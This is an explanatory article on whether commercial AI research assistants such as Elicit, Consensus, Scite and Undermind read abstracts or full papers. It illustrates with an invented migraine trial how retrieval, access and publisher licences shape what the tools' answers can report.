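# Abstracts or full papers: what commercial research assistants read

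## How a research assistant gets from a question to the text it reads

An AI research assistant is a product that finds scientific papers and uses a language model to answer questions from them or tabulate their contents. Elicit, Consensus, Scite and Undermind specialise in this. The big chatbot companies compete with them through deep research products, which are agents that run many searches and then write a long cited report. With either kind, the user types a question in ordinary language and gets back prose or a table, with citations.

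A reader cannot tell from a citation how much of the paper the tool had when it wrote the sentence. Sometimes it had the whole article, but for many papers it had only the abstract. *LitSearch* (Ajith, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 134 words for the title and abstract and 6,041 for the full text in a collection of about 64,000 papers on machine learning and language processing.

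Suppose a journal publishes an ordinary trial of a new migraine drug. The investigators randomly assign 300 adults to the drug or a placebo, 150 to each. The abstract gives the number of participants and the main result, 1.8 fewer migraine days a month on the drug than on placebo, and calls the drug effective and well tolerated. Only the body of the paper reports that 27 people on the drug (18%) dropped out, against 9 on placebo (6%). It also shows that among the 90 participants with chronic migraine, who have headaches on at least half the days of the month, the difference from placebo was only 0.2 days a month. A table of harms lists raised liver enzymes in 12 people on the drug and one on placebo. A user then asks a research assistant whether the drug works and whether it is safe.

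### From the index to a shortlist

A research assistant starts from an index, a database of records that each contain a title, authors, a journal, a date and, if available, an abstract. Many specialised products draw on the same two open indexes: OpenAlex, run by a nonprofit, and Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

Indexes don't always have a paper's abstract. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found that 107.3 million of the 271.3 million standard records in OpenAlex, or 40%, had no abstract in November 2025. Some publishers never send abstracts to Crossref, the registry that supplies much of the data, and copyright stops OpenAlex from passing on others. The index has since grown to 477 million works, mostly by adding 192 million records from data repositories and similar sources (OpenAlex, 2026). The 40% figure covers all standard records, though, including library guides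 and front matter, and abstracts are much more widely available for biomedical papers. In a sample of 4,000 of them, *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) reports abstracts for 99.4% in OpenAlex and 98.3% in Semantic Scholar, but only 75.4% in Crossref.

Next, the tool retrieves candidate papers from the index. Most products now combine keyword search with semantic search. In semantic search, a model turns the question and each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software picks the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The results depend heavily on which text the developers chose to embed. Keenious, a literature search tool, matches queries against titles and abstracts only, and warns on an undated help page that a search will miss a publication that covers the topic only in its body. A Keenious search for "migraine prevention" would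 find the migraine trial, but a search for "liver enzymes" would miss it.

Searching the body of papers as well as their abstracts closes some of that gap. Ai2 has published the whole pipeline of one tool that does this. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model first rewrites the user's question for two separate searches. One covers more than 100 million abstracts. The other covers passages of up to 480 tokens (roughly 350 words) cut from 11.7 million full-text papers. Together they return up to 20 abstracts and 256 passages.

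The next step is reranking, in which a second model takes the question and each candidate text together, scores how well they match, and passes on the best 50. Commercial products can keep a smaller share. *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025), an independent review by a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how the product's Pro mode cuts about 1,500 candidates to 20, weighing citation counts, recency and journal reputation as well as relevance. In a longer search that Tay documented, Consensus began with 1,047 hits and discarded 333 because they were duplicates or had no abstract. A paper with only a title may therefore be dropped before any model can read it. A trial that isn't shortlisted adds nothing to the answer, even if its full text is freely available.

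### Fetching the paper, or making do with the abstract

The tool then looks for the full text of the remaining papers. This comes mostly from open-access copies, which anyone can read online for free. OpenAlex stores more than 50 million PDFs, according to its 2026 help page *Fulltext*, and Ai2 assembled 45 million open-access papers for OpenScholar, an earlier question-answering system. Some tools also have licenses from publishers to index or show paywalled articles. Semantic Scholar has such licenses, although much of its data still consists of titles and abstracts, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (May 2026), a blog on scholarly publishing. If the tool can't get the full text from these sources, users can supply it themselves. Elicit accepts uploads and also offers a browser extension that fetches PDFs through the user's library login.

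Once a tool has a PDF, software still has to turn the page images and columns into text a model can process. OpenAlex has a machine-readable version of about 43 million of its 50 million files. Its parser gets little or nothing from scanned pages, and some converted files have sections cut short. If the parser drops the harms table from the migraine trial, the tool's "full text" will lack the information the user asked for.

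When no copy turns up, the usual fallback is the abstract. The tool keeps the paper and works from the summary, a rule that Elicit's *Improve column results*, an undated help page, states openly. The papers behind a single answer can therefore stand at different access levels:

- **Title.** The tool can establish that the trial exists and roughly what it was about.
- **Abstract.** It also has whatever the investigators chose to put in their summary. Describing a paper from this much is abstract-only reading.
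- **Snippet.** It has a short passage that a search returned, from the paper or from a page about it. A paragraph on side effects would answer the safety question and leave out the dropouts.
- **Full text.** It has the body, with methods, results and tables, as far as it can parse them.

The last step is writing the answer. In Ai2's tool, a model copies relevant quotes from each paper's passages, drops papers that yield none, sorts the quotes into themes and writes one section per theme, with a citation for each claim. *Lit3R* (2026), a newer research system, gives its model much more material, supplying the text, figures and tables of the 50 best candidates. It checks each paper separately for evidence, then combines the papers that have some. Many products also extract data, pulling set items such as sample size from each paper into a table. The table and the written answer can draw on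 different text. Singh and colleagues choose the columns of their comparison tables from abstracts and fill the cells from full text.

### Three meanings of "uses full text"

A vendor can truthfully say that a product "uses full text" if it does any of three quite different things: search the body of papers, read the body while writing an answer, or let the user chat with one PDF.

A tool that uses the full text only for searching could find the migraine trial through the words "liver enzymes" and then describe it from the abstract. *List of academic search engines that use Large Language models* (2023) noted similar behavior in Elicit and Dimensions, another research database. Both had access to full text but appeared to write their direct answers from abstracts, though Elicit did seem to use the full text for its table. Connectors, which let a chatbot query an outside collection of papers,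 can also separate searching from reading. Anthropic's undated page for the Consensus connector lists search and full-text retrieval as separate tools, so a chatbot can call the first without calling the second.

The TMC Library, which serves the Texas Medical Center, describes a Consensus feature called Ask Paper, which lets the user chat with a single paper by asking about its methods or results. Even if Ask Paper works very well, its answers about one paper don't show how Consensus handled the other 19 in a 20-paper answer.

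Even careful reviewers can be wrong about when a tool reads the full text of a paper. McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, an autumn 2025 test of Consensus and other tools, originally stated that the Pro and Deep modes always use the full text. It now carries a correction, because those modes use the full text only when they can get it. To judge an answer, a reader needs to know whether the tool read the body of each cited paper when writing about it.

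### What an abstract-only tool can do with the trial

Suppose the migraine trial sits behind a paywall and the tool has fallen back on the abstract.

| Item | Where the paper gives it | Sound response from the abstract | Tempting guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Abstract | 1.8 fewer migraine days a month | None needed |
| Sample size | Abstract | 300 randomised | 300 completed the trial (in fact 264) |
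| Dropout rate | Body | Leave blank | "Low", or a figure typical of such trials |
| Effect in chronic migraine | Body | Leave blank | 1.8 days, carried over from the whole group |
| Harms | Table in the body | Leave the counts blank; at most, quote the investigators' "well tolerated" | "No safety concerns" |

A blank is the right result in three of these rows, but it is easy to misread. "Not found" may mean that the investigators never reported dropouts, or only that the tool never had the relevant page. Someone assessing the quality of trials needs to know which, because failing to report dropouts counts against a trial.

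The invented abstract is fairly realistic about harms. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* examined 182 abstracts and found that only 6 (3.3%) reported adverse events. About half gave the number of participants randomised to each group, and 19 (10.4%) gave the number analysed. In nursing trials, *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts* found that fewer than a fifth reported harms, but more than 80% gave the numbers analysed. The harms column is therefore likely to be incomplete in both fields, while the completeness of the sample-size column depends on the field. Two specialties are a limited basis for generalising, and abstracts may well be more complete in journals that impose a strict format on them.

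More care by the language model would not fix the error in the harms row. A tool that writes that the drug was well tolerated has repeated the abstract accurately, but the abstract is misleading. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* gathered 17 studies of biomedical papers and found a median inconsistency of 39% between abstracts and full reports (range 4% to 78%). The figure counts small mismatches as well as serious ones, so it is not a rate of wrong conclusions. It does show that abstracts do not always match their papers, even on the points they cover.

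### Three kinds of error

The TMC Library guide separates three errors: the tool cites a paper that does not exist, states something false from the model's memory with no source, or cites a real paper but misreports what it says. People tend to call every mistake by these tools a hallucination, which makes it harder to tell which errors missing text causes.

Specialised tools have largely solved the problem of citing papers that don't exist. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, sketches how this can work. The database gives every stored passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a claim. Ordinary code then replaces it with the reference. If the model makes up an identifier, the code finds no match and flags it. This check needs only a title in the index, so a tool can pass it on every citation without having read any of the papers.

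Whether a research assistant makes claims with no source depends mostly on whether its developers let the model answer from memory. Ai2's team at first did not. Their tool then failed to answer some questions when the retrieved passages were irrelevant, so Singh and colleagues let the model fill such gaps and instructed it to label those answers as coming from its own memory. Missing text can therefore lead to more of these claims, but the label lets readers identify them. The TMC guide states that Consensus can make errors only by misreading real papers. One of the McGill Office for Science and Society's tests seems to conflict with this. Asked about cancer treatment for "rectal meningioma", a disease the tester had made up, Consensus replied that research was limited because the condition is extremely rare, a claim that is hard to trace to any real paper.

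Access level matters most for source faithfulness, meaning whether a real, cited paper contains what the tool attributes to it. In August 2025 Tay estimated, from the studies then available, that around 80% of the cited claims from the best deep research tools were supported. Plenty of the failures must have happened when the tool had the right text, since models also misread what they have. But an abstract-only tool that fills in the migraine trial's dropout rate has no text containing that figure. If it has learned that such trials usually lose a tenth of their participants, and writes "10%" with a citation to this one, the identifier check will pass it. *LitTraceQA* (2026), a test for question-answering systems, is designed around this gap and separately scores finding the right paper, locating the evidence inside it and giving the right answer.

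Faithfulness also depends on which text the checker compares the claim with. A checker given only the migraine abstract will mark "well tolerated" as supported, because the phrase agrees with the abstract, even though it misrepresents the full paper.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because the answer contains no false sentence to check. An answer can correctly state that the drug cut migraine days by 1.8 a month and cite the trial. But a reader with chronic migraine won't learn from it that the drug did almost nothing for people like them, or that 12 of the 150 people who took it had raised liver enzymes.

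## Product documents: how Elicit, Consensus and tools built on Semantic Scholar choose text

Whether an answer about the migraine trial mentions liver enzymes depends partly on the developers' rules for which papers the software tries to open, when it tries, and what it uses if it can't open them. Elicit explains many of its rules on its help pages. Librarians have worked out a good deal about Consensus and Undermind by using them, and Ai2 has explained much of how its own tools work.

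### Elicit's fallback rule

Elicit searches more than 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. According to Elicit, it can analyse the full text if the paper is open access, or if the user has Elicit's browser extension and a subscription to the journal. Otherwise it works from the title and abstract. Two people who ask the same question and get the same list of papers can therefore end up with different tables if only one of them has a university login.

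The same help page lists *Nature*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* among the journals that Elicit includes. This means a search can find papers from these journals, but reading past the abstract still requires open access or a subscription.

Elicit ranks papers by using embeddings to compare the question with every paper in its index, and it also weighs citation counts and recency. Language models then reorder the top 1,000, according to Elicit's undated product page *AI search for researchers*. In an older description, Elicit said it narrowed the results to 500. Elicit doesn't say in either account which text it embeds. If it embeds only abstracts, a search for "liver enzymes" would miss the migraine trial, as it would in Keenious.

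### Screening and extraction use different text

Elicit's most elaborate workflow is for systematic reviews, which try to find and assess every study on a question using rules set in advance. An undated help page describes the workflow's stages. It covers exclusion reasons, a feature that Elicit's changelog lists under 2 April 2026 (Elicit, 2026).

| Stage | Text used | If Elicit has no full text |
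|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Index records, plus any PDFs the user uploads | The paper stays in |
| Abstract screening (on unless the user turns it off) | Title and abstract | No effect |
| Full-text screening (optional) | Full text | The user decides whether the abstract is enough |
| Extraction | Full text where Elicit has it | Elicit uses the abstract |
| Report | Extracted data from the 80 top-scoring papers by default | The report has only what the abstract supplied |

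A review starts with up to 1,000 papers from Elicit's own search, and users on the largest plan can add more, up to a total of 40,000. The paid plans raise the limit on the final report to 135 or 200 papers, so a large review can screen thousands of abstracts to produce a report on at most 200 papers.

Elicit automatically looks for the full texts of papers that have passed abstract screening. A paper fails screening if it misses any one criterion. Someone reviewing liver damage from migraine drugs might add the criterion "reports liver enzymes". If a trial reports them in its harms table but not in its abstract, Elicit could well exclude the trial without checking the table. The user can restore the paper by overriding the decision or lowering the screening threshold, but has to suspect a problem first.

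Elicit recommends leaving such criteria to the full-text stage, where the user can set entirely different criteria from those used to screen abstracts. Its examples are exact population definitions, such as adults rather than adolescents, and specific outcome measures. Turning off abstract screening doesn't help much, because it also turns off full-text screening and sends every gathered paper straight to extraction.

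Elicit reports that its search retrieved 95% of the studies included in 888 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health, and that its abstract screening keeps 97% of relevant papers. If both rates held in the same review, about 92 of every 100 relevant papers would reach the search for full text. That is a good result, and the screening rate is close to the 98% Elicit gives for two human reviewers working together on abstracts. But a relevant paper is presumably more likely to be lost if its key fact appears only in the body.

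How much of a full paper Elicit can read also depends on the user's plan. It can take data from charts and diagrams only on the Scale and Enterprise plans, and only if the user switches figure extraction on. If the migraine investigators had shown the result for chronic migraine only in a bar chart, a Pro user might get a blank for that result even though Elicit had the full paper.

### When Elicit can't get the paper

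After full-text screening, Elicit shows how many papers it treated as ineligible because it couldn't get their text. Users can still include these papers based on their abstracts if the review's methods allow it. If the migraine trial is behind a paywall, including it gives the reviewers a row with no counts of harms. Leaving it out means that the review's coverage depends on how publishers charge for access. Users can avoid this problem by uploading the PDF of each missing paper.

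The browser extension automates that work. The user logs in to a library or publisher website, or gives Elicit the address of the university's proxy server for use off campus. When the review reaches extraction, the extension downloads PDFs through those logins. Elicit says the credentials stay on the user's device. It lists which papers it retrieved, which need a further login and which are unavailable. For those that need a login, the user can sign in at the publisher's site and retry. Downloading and extraction run at the same time, so someone who opens the table early may see values that come from abstracts and change once the PDFs arrive.

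Elicit reports that the extension adds an average of 30 percentage points more full-text papers to the extraction step, even for users with no subscriptions. The help page on full-text screening gives the gain as roughly 30% more papers than Elicit finds alone. In about April 2025, Elicit said it had the full text of 40% of the papers in an average report. Adding 30 percentage points would raise that share to 70%, while finding 30% more papers would raise it to 52%. The announcement of the extension also uses percentage points, so Elicit probably means the larger gain.

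A tool for using subscriptions can also help people who have none, probably because some publishers block automated downloads of PDFs that anyone can open in a browser. Elicit labels papers whose PDF it can locate but not download, and gives publishers' restrictions as the usual reason.

The extension does less for Elicit's shorter research reports, which automatically run the same kind of search, screening and extraction. Elicit said in its announcement that it wouldn't add full texts to a report by default. The user would have to open the extraction results of a finished report, wait for Elicit to fetch the papers, and then generate the report again. The current help page lists the extension as available only for systematic reviews, on Pro plans and above, so it may no longer work for reports at all. Either way, readers can assume that Elicit produced the first report without using the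 extension.

### What has changed since February 2024

Elicit's written answers and its tables used to differ much more in the text they used. Tay (2024), in *Recap of AI powered search tool- Elicit Webinar on 29 Feb 2024*, summarised a presentation to librarians by Jungwon Byun, Elicit's cofounder. The answer at the top of the results page drew only on the abstracts of the top four papers, or the top eight for paying users. The table underneath could use full text where Elicit had it.

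In that version, the summary of the migraine trial would have described the drug as well tolerated. If the paper was open access, the adverse events column of a table on the same screen could have listed 12 people with raised liver enzymes. Most people read the summary first, and some never get to the table.

Elicit's research reports, introduced in February 2025, reduced this split because they draw on the extraction step and so can include facts from the body of a paper. The fallback rule stayed the same. In an email from about May 2025, Ahmad, who worked on growth at Elicit, told users that columns drew on the full text of open-access papers and on the abstract alone for everything else. The quick search, Find Papers, still returned up to eight papers with a summary. An updated version, apparently from October 2025, listed up to 500 papers and let users chat about them. The chat automatically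 used the full text if Elicit had it.

The biggest change came in 2026. Elicit launched its current Research Agent on 5 August and announced on 30 September that Find Papers and Extract Data were becoming skills inside it. Users can now search, extract data and write in one conversation. According to Elicit, the agent searches regulatory filings, press releases, product labels and the open web as well as papers.

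In an Elicit systematic review, the user knows that one stage uses abstracts and another uses full text. It is harder to predict what the agent will read, because it plans its own steps and its help page doesn't specify when it opens a paper's full text and when it uses only the abstract. Elicit's fallback rule for papers whose full text it can't get presumably still applies, since the agent searches the same 138 million papers. But the agent could also read only the abstract of a paper whose full text it can open.

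The user has some control over this through an effort setting with five levels, from Fastest to Smartest, which sets how many sources the agent reads and how far it follows a lead. Elicit says the top level can catch, for example, that a study with a long follow-up measured its outcome only in the first two weeks. Abstracts often omit that kind of detail, so at that level the agent must read the body of at least some papers. Users on the free Basic plan get only Fastest.

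### How Consensus cuts 1,500 candidates to 10, 20 or 50

Consensus combines keyword and semantic search (hybrid search), then reranks the top 1,500 results. The quality measures used in the reranking, such as citations and journal reputation, all come from a paper's record, so Consensus can calculate them even for papers it cannot open. A much-cited trial in a prestigious paywalled journal may therefore outrank a similar open-access trial that Consensus could have read in full. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

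The number of papers Consensus uses for an answer depends on the mode. Tay's *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (2025) gives limits of 10 papers for Quick, 20 for Pro and 50 for Deep as of November 2025. *Consensus*, an undated guide from the University of Central Arkansas, lists the same limits for Pro and Deep and adds that Deep runs up to 20 searches.

Accounts differ on which text Consensus reads, probably in part because they date from different times. According to the corrected McGill article, Pro and Deep use full text when they can get it. Tay wrote in late 2025 that Deep could do so only for free papers. Tay (2026) reports in *Lost in the AI Search Maze?* that by September 2026 Consensus had deals with several publishers, including Sage and Wiley, that let it index and access full text. The Bentley University library describes a search of titles and abstracts. That may be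 an older version, or Consensus may search abstracts first and use the full text only when it writes. None of these accounts says that Quick reads full text, so it is safer to assume that a Quick answer is based on up to 10 abstracts.

In autumn 2025 Consensus rebuilt Pro and Deep around several cooperating agents. OpenAI, whose GPT-5 model the system used, describes a planning agent that breaks down the question, a search agent, a reading agent that interprets papers one at a time or in batches, and an analysis agent that combines the results. The search agent can draw on the user's own library as well as the index, so users can add papers that Consensus can't otherwise open. The name "reading agent" doesn't show whether the agent reads full papers, since a model can also interpret batches of abstracts.

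Consensus also connects to LibKey, a service that links a paper to the copy a reader's library has paid for. The link doesn't give Consensus the full text, so in late 2025 a student could open a subscribed article for which Consensus had only the abstract. At that time Elicit, with its extension, was the only tool Tay knew of that fed articles from a library's subscriptions directly into its own analysis.

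The access level can also affect the Consensus Meter, which sorts papers into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no" for a yes-or-no question. In one Deep search on whether chess training improves children's school results, the meter put seven studies under "yes", two under "possibly", four under "mixed" and four under "no". Tay objects that this is vote counting, in which a study of 50 people counts as much as a study of 5,000. Missing text could make this problem worse. The migraine trial's abstract supports a clear "yes" on whether the drug prevents migraine, but a model with the whole paper might well classify it as "mixed", because the drug barely helped people with chronic migraine.

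### A Deep Search run, step by step

Deep Search shows users a flow diagram modelled on those in published systematic reviews. In late 2025, Tay recorded each step of a run that began with 1,047 hits.

| Step | Change | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 searches | +1,004 | 1,004 |
| Following citations | +43 | 1,047 |
| Removing duplicates and papers without abstracts | −333 | 714 |
| Removing papers of low semantic relevance | −141 | 573 |
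| Selecting papers for the report | −523 | 50 |

The 333 removals include both duplicates and papers without abstracts. Removing duplicates loses nothing, and 20 overlapping searches are bound to return many of them, but removing a paper because it has no abstract can lose a relevant study. The diagram gives only the total, so the number of papers actually lost could be anywhere from a handful to a few hundred.

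In the last and largest cut, only 50 of the 573 eligible papers, or about 9%, reached the report. Tay points out that users can't inspect the ranking that chose them, and the paper in 51st place might have been the critical one. When Tay repeated searches a few minutes apart, the rankings shifted slightly, although the top 10 to 20 papers mostly stayed the same. Papers near the cutoff are presumably the most likely to be included in one search and left out of the next.

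An icon beside each citation in the Consensus report shows whether the tool read the full paper or only the abstract, but none of the steps in the diagram separates the two. The 50 papers could be nearly all full texts in a field such as genomics, where open access is common, and mostly abstracts in the humanities.

### What Semantic Scholar supplies to Undermind and Ai2's tools

Undermind takes its papers from Semantic Scholar and similar open sources. As of September 2026, it had no deals with publishers, and it had the full text of open-access papers but only the titles and abstracts of paywalled ones. Tay still rates it above Consensus for finding papers on some difficult questions, but warns that it may be at a disadvantage when the relevant information is only in the full text of a paywalled paper.

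Undermind asks the user some clarifying questions and then searches in rounds for up to about 10 minutes. According to Tay's summary, an early white paper by the company estimates by modelling that a search has found 80% to 98% of the relevant papers once it has evaluated 150 to 300 candidates. That estimate needs some care when much of the literature is paywalled, because Undermind can judge a paper's relevance only from the text it has. If the migraine trial's abstract gives no hint of liver problems, Undermind could reject the paper and stop searching without lowering its estimate of completeness.

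The newer version, Undermind Projects, lets a user run several deep searches on different parts of a topic and merge the papers into one library before writing a report. A second search on "migraine drug trials" might find the paper that a search on liver toxicity missed, but it would still bring in only the abstract.

Ai2, which owns Semantic Scholar, uses the same data in its own tools. Ai2 Scholar QA has two searches, one over full-text passages and one over abstracts. The full-text search covers roughly one-ninth as many papers as the abstract search. It can find a trial from a sentence anywhere in the paper, while trials outside the full-text set have to be found and described from their abstracts.

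Ai2 Paper Finder, which looks for papers without writing a long report about them, shows how abstracts and passages come together. Tay (2025), in *Ai2 Paper Finder and Futurehouse PaperQA2*, quotes Ai2's explanation at length. A language model first splits the request into separate criteria. For "migraine prevention trials that report liver side effects", these might be a trial design, a preventive drug and a liver outcome. After the search, a second step assembles a short document on each candidate, containing:

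- the title and abstract;
- the snippets that the search returned from the paper, in their original order and with their section headings;
- snippets from other papers that cite it, if the search returned any.

A model scores the paper on each criterion from this document, then combines the scores. In the thorough mode, it also writes new queries based on the best papers so far, follows their citations in both directions and repeats the process for several rounds. The default fast mode skips those extra rounds.

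So Paper Finder can judge a paper on more than its abstract without reading it from start to finish. If the migraine trial is open access, a snippet from the section on harms may be enough to show that it meets the liver criterion. The method is weaker when a query combines several requirements that are each met in a different part of the paper, which Ai2 lists as a known difficulty. A request for trials with a chronic migraine subgroup, a low dropout rate and liver tests fits this description.

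Paper Finder can also use citing snippets to identify relevant papers, even paywalled ones. For example, if an open-access review includes a sentence such as "raised liver enzymes occurred in 12 patients" and cites the migraine trial, Paper Finder can use that sentence to identify the trial as relevant. Relying on the sentence to describe the trial is risky, because the reviewers may have misreported it.

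Ai2 also offers Asta, which Tay groups with Undermind among the academic deep research tools. Semantic Scholar's open data don't include the body text of paywalled papers, so the developer of any agent built on it would need to get that text from a publisher or the user.

### From the pipeline to a single sentence

Suppose an Elicit report calls the migraine drug "well tolerated" and cites the trial, and Elicit had the full paper. A reader can tell from the help pages that Elicit could have used the harms table, but not whether it did, because the same phrase appears in the abstract, which is part of the full text.

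Elicit attaches supporting quotes to the values in its extraction table and lets users export those quotes with the table, which helps users see what text a value came from. If the quote beside "adverse events" comes from the abstract, the user has a good reason to open the PDF. But each quote belongs to a cell in the table, and a sentence in Elicit's report may combine cells from several papers or leave out the one that mattered.

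Elicit's descriptions of the Research Agent differ on how precisely it links claims to sources. On a product page titled *Research Agent*, the company promises a link from every claim to the exact passage, table or figure that supports it. According to the help page, clicking a citation opens the paper or web page that the claim came from. Finding one claim in a 6,000-word article is much more work than checking a highlighted passage. Even an exact link shows only the text that supports the claim, not whether the model also saw any table that contradicts it.

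Records of individual runs can fill in some of this. Falcon is a deep search tool from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science. In spring 2025, it listed the evidence it had considered under each reference, including evidence it didn't use. In one of Tay's tests, it considered 45 sources, rated 20 as relevant and cited 14. A user could therefore see whether Falcon had found a passage on liver enzymes but not used it. But Falcon typically showed the model's summary of an excerpt, so the user still had to open the paper to check the original wording.

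## Licences and contracts: what publishers let a tool read

A tool can hold the full text of the migraine trial without permission to use the harms table in an answer. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic papers, has worked under a similar limit for about twenty years. Publishers let its software crawl paywalled articles, so a search for "liver enzymes" can find the trial through a table that the searcher can't open. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*, an undated policy page, requires publishers to show everyone who clicks on a result at least the complete abstract or the first full page.

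### Four rights

Contracts for AI tools divide the permissions more finely. Four rights matter here, and a publisher can grant some and withhold the rest.

| Right | What the tool may do with the migraine trial |
|---|---|
| To index | Match a search for "liver enzymes" to the harms table |
| To quote | Show the user a sentence or two from the body |
| To let a model read | Give the harms table to a language model that is writing an answer |
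| To train | Use the article to adjust a model's own parameters |

EBSCO, which supplies journals and databases to libraries, treats reading and training as separate products. According to EBSCO's *Bring Publisher Content Into AI Workflows*, an undated page for publishers, publishers can earn a fee each time an AI system retrieves their content to answer a question. The system may not store the text or train on it. Training requires a separate contract with its own scope and duration.

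A publisher's "AI deal" may cover only training, so news of one doesn't show that any research assistant can read the publisher's journals. Taylor & Francis and Wiley, for example, have licensed content as training data to companies such as Microsoft, according to *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to AI*, a guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) Library. A model trained on a paper may have learned something about it but can't point to the passage, so training does little for someone who wants to check a citation.

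### Scite: describing a paper through the papers that cite it

Most companies that make these tools want a paper's full text so that their tools can describe that paper, whereas Scite mainly wants the paper's sentences about other people's work.

Publishers supply Scite with the full text of articles under indexing agreements. Scite's software finds each place where an article cites something, copies the passage, and records which section it came from. It then matches the reference to a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published work. A classifier labels each passage, which Scite calls a citation statement, as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Brody (2021) reports in *Scite*, a review in a medical librarians' journal, that the company trained the classifier on more than 40,000 citation statements. In 2021 Sage gave Scite the full text of all its articles for this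 purpose, according to the trade publisher Information Today.

Scite can therefore answer questions about the migraine trial without access to the trial's paper. Suppose a review in a Sage journal cites the trial and describes the drug as "effective and well tolerated". Scite can show that sentence and base an answer on it, even if the trial's own publisher has no agreement with Scite. If the reviewers studied the harms table, the citation statement may give the user a better account of the trial than the abstract does. But if they read only the abstract, Scite repeats the abstract's misleading phrase, which now seems to have independent support.

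The labels don't solve this, because a classifier can detect that the review agrees with the trial but not whether the reviewers checked. Brody also notes that Scite classifies individual claims, so a contrasting statement doesn't necessarily mean the cited paper is wrong. Because the developers trained the classifier to be cautious, it puts most citations under "mentioning", which adds little to an ordinary citation count.

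Scite is missing some citation statements because its agreements with publishers have gaps. In June 2021 Brody looked up a guideline on literature searching and found that Scite listed 835 publications citing it but had only 590 citation statements. One article can supply several statements, so at least 245 of the citing publications (29%) supplied none, presumably in most cases because Scite lacked their text.

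Scite's page for each paper has two buttons that are easy to confuse. In *Features and Limitations of Scite Assistant and Scite MCP*, a 2026 post for the University of Hong Kong Libraries, Mi explains that one summarises the paper itself and the other summarises what later papers say about it. Someone looking for a trial's dropout rate should try the first, since later papers rarely repeat such details.

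Scite also has a connector for ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. An indexing agreement lets Scite process a publisher's articles, but it doesn't automatically let Scite pass them to another company's model. Under Scite's rules for publishers, the connector shows only permissively licensed text unless the publisher has signed an amendment that allows more. Library Learning Space, a news site for librarians, reported that at launch the connector gave access only to open-access articles, and that talks with publishers about paywalled text were under way.

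Scite's rules exclude even some open-access licences. Many free articles carry Creative Commons licences, a standard set of terms for reuse, and the excluded ones are probably those that forbid commercial use or altered versions. A patient could then read the migraine trial on the journal's website, while a chatbot connected to Scite would have to answer without the trial's harms table.

### The deals that changed what Consensus can read

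An earlier guide from SMU Libraries describes Consensus as typically limited to open-access full text. In May 2025, the founders of Consensus asked scholarly publishers in Baltimore for a no-fee licence modelled on publishers' arrangements with Google Scholar. Consensus would index the full text, show users only snippets and link to the publisher's site, according to the recording, *How Researchers Are Embracing AI Search* (Olsen, 2025).

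Several publishers have since signed. ZSR Library's *Consensus Trial through ZSR*, which announces a year-long trial at Wake Forest University ending in April 2027, lists Wiley, Taylor & Francis, Sage and the American Chemical Society (ACS). By September 2026, Tay's list added De Gruyter Brill and the American Psychological Association (APA). Neither list includes Elsevier or Springer Nature, two of the largest publishers, although Tay's ends with "and more".

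If the migraine trial is in a Wiley journal, Consensus may now be able to use the harms table, depending on the mode and on what Wiley's contract permits.

The De Gruyter Brill agreement is unusually clear on that last point. The publisher, which works mainly in the humanities and social sciences, lets Consensus index and analyse the full text of its journals but not use them to train AI models. Analysis goes further than the indexing and snippets in the Baltimore offer, and presumably includes letting a model read the articles. The announcement mentions only journals, so historians and philosophers can't assume that Consensus can read the publisher's books.

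Wiley has also made deals with AI companies. In May 2025 it agreed to bring its content into Perplexity's AI search for educators and students (*Wiley and Perplexity Announce New AI Search Partnership*). Two months later, *Wiley Partners with Anthropic to Accelerate Responsible AI Integration Across Scholarly Research* described plans for a pilot that would let people at participating universities use Wiley journal articles in Claude.

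Each of those deals linked one publisher to one AI company. The Wiley AI Gateway links many publishers to many AI companies through a single connection. Claude, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Amazon's AWS Marketplace connect to it, and other publishers can make their journals available through it. When Research Information's *Wiley launches interoperable AI platform* reported the launch, Sage and the American Society for Microbiology had agreed to join, but only beta customers could use the Gateway.

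Wiley promises AI developers that its content feeds will "eliminate hallucinations and bias". That promise is too strong, since a model can still misread an article when it has the full text.

### Tools run by companies that hold the text

Elsevier publishes journals, including *The Lancet*, and owns Scopus, a database of records from more than 7,000 publishers. It sells three AI products, Scopus AI, ScienceDirect AI and LeapSpace, which draw on different mixtures of its journals and Scopus records. *Scopus AI Deep Research and ScienceDirect AI Trial* (Tay, 2025) describes the first two, and Elsevier's press release *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with new agentic capabilities* (2026) gives figures for the third.

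| Product | Text it draws on | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus AI | Titles and abstracts from many publishers | October 2025 |
| ScienceDirect AI | Full text of articles and books on Elsevier's own platform; Scopus abstracts if the user switches them on | October 2025 |
| LeapSpace | More than 20 million full-text articles and books from Elsevier and its partners, plus more than 100 million Scopus records | June 2026 |

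Scopus AI couldn't use the migraine trial's harms table, regardless of who published the trial. ScienceDirect AI could use it if the trial appeared in an Elsevier journal. The tool also reads some articles from other publishers, but only those under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that requires little more than crediting the authors.

LeapSpace could use the table if Elsevier had licensed that article. It launched in January 2026 with agreements from Emerald, IOP Publishing, Sage and NEJM Group, which publishes the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The launch announcement, *LeapSpace goes live* (2026), put the collection at more than 18 million full texts. By June, Elsevier reported more than 1,000 new licensing partners, but the collection had grown by only about 2 million texts. Most of the new partners are presumably small or had supplied little by then. Elsevier also indexes only "selected"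 text from its partners, so LeapSpace may lack a paper even if its publisher is a partner.

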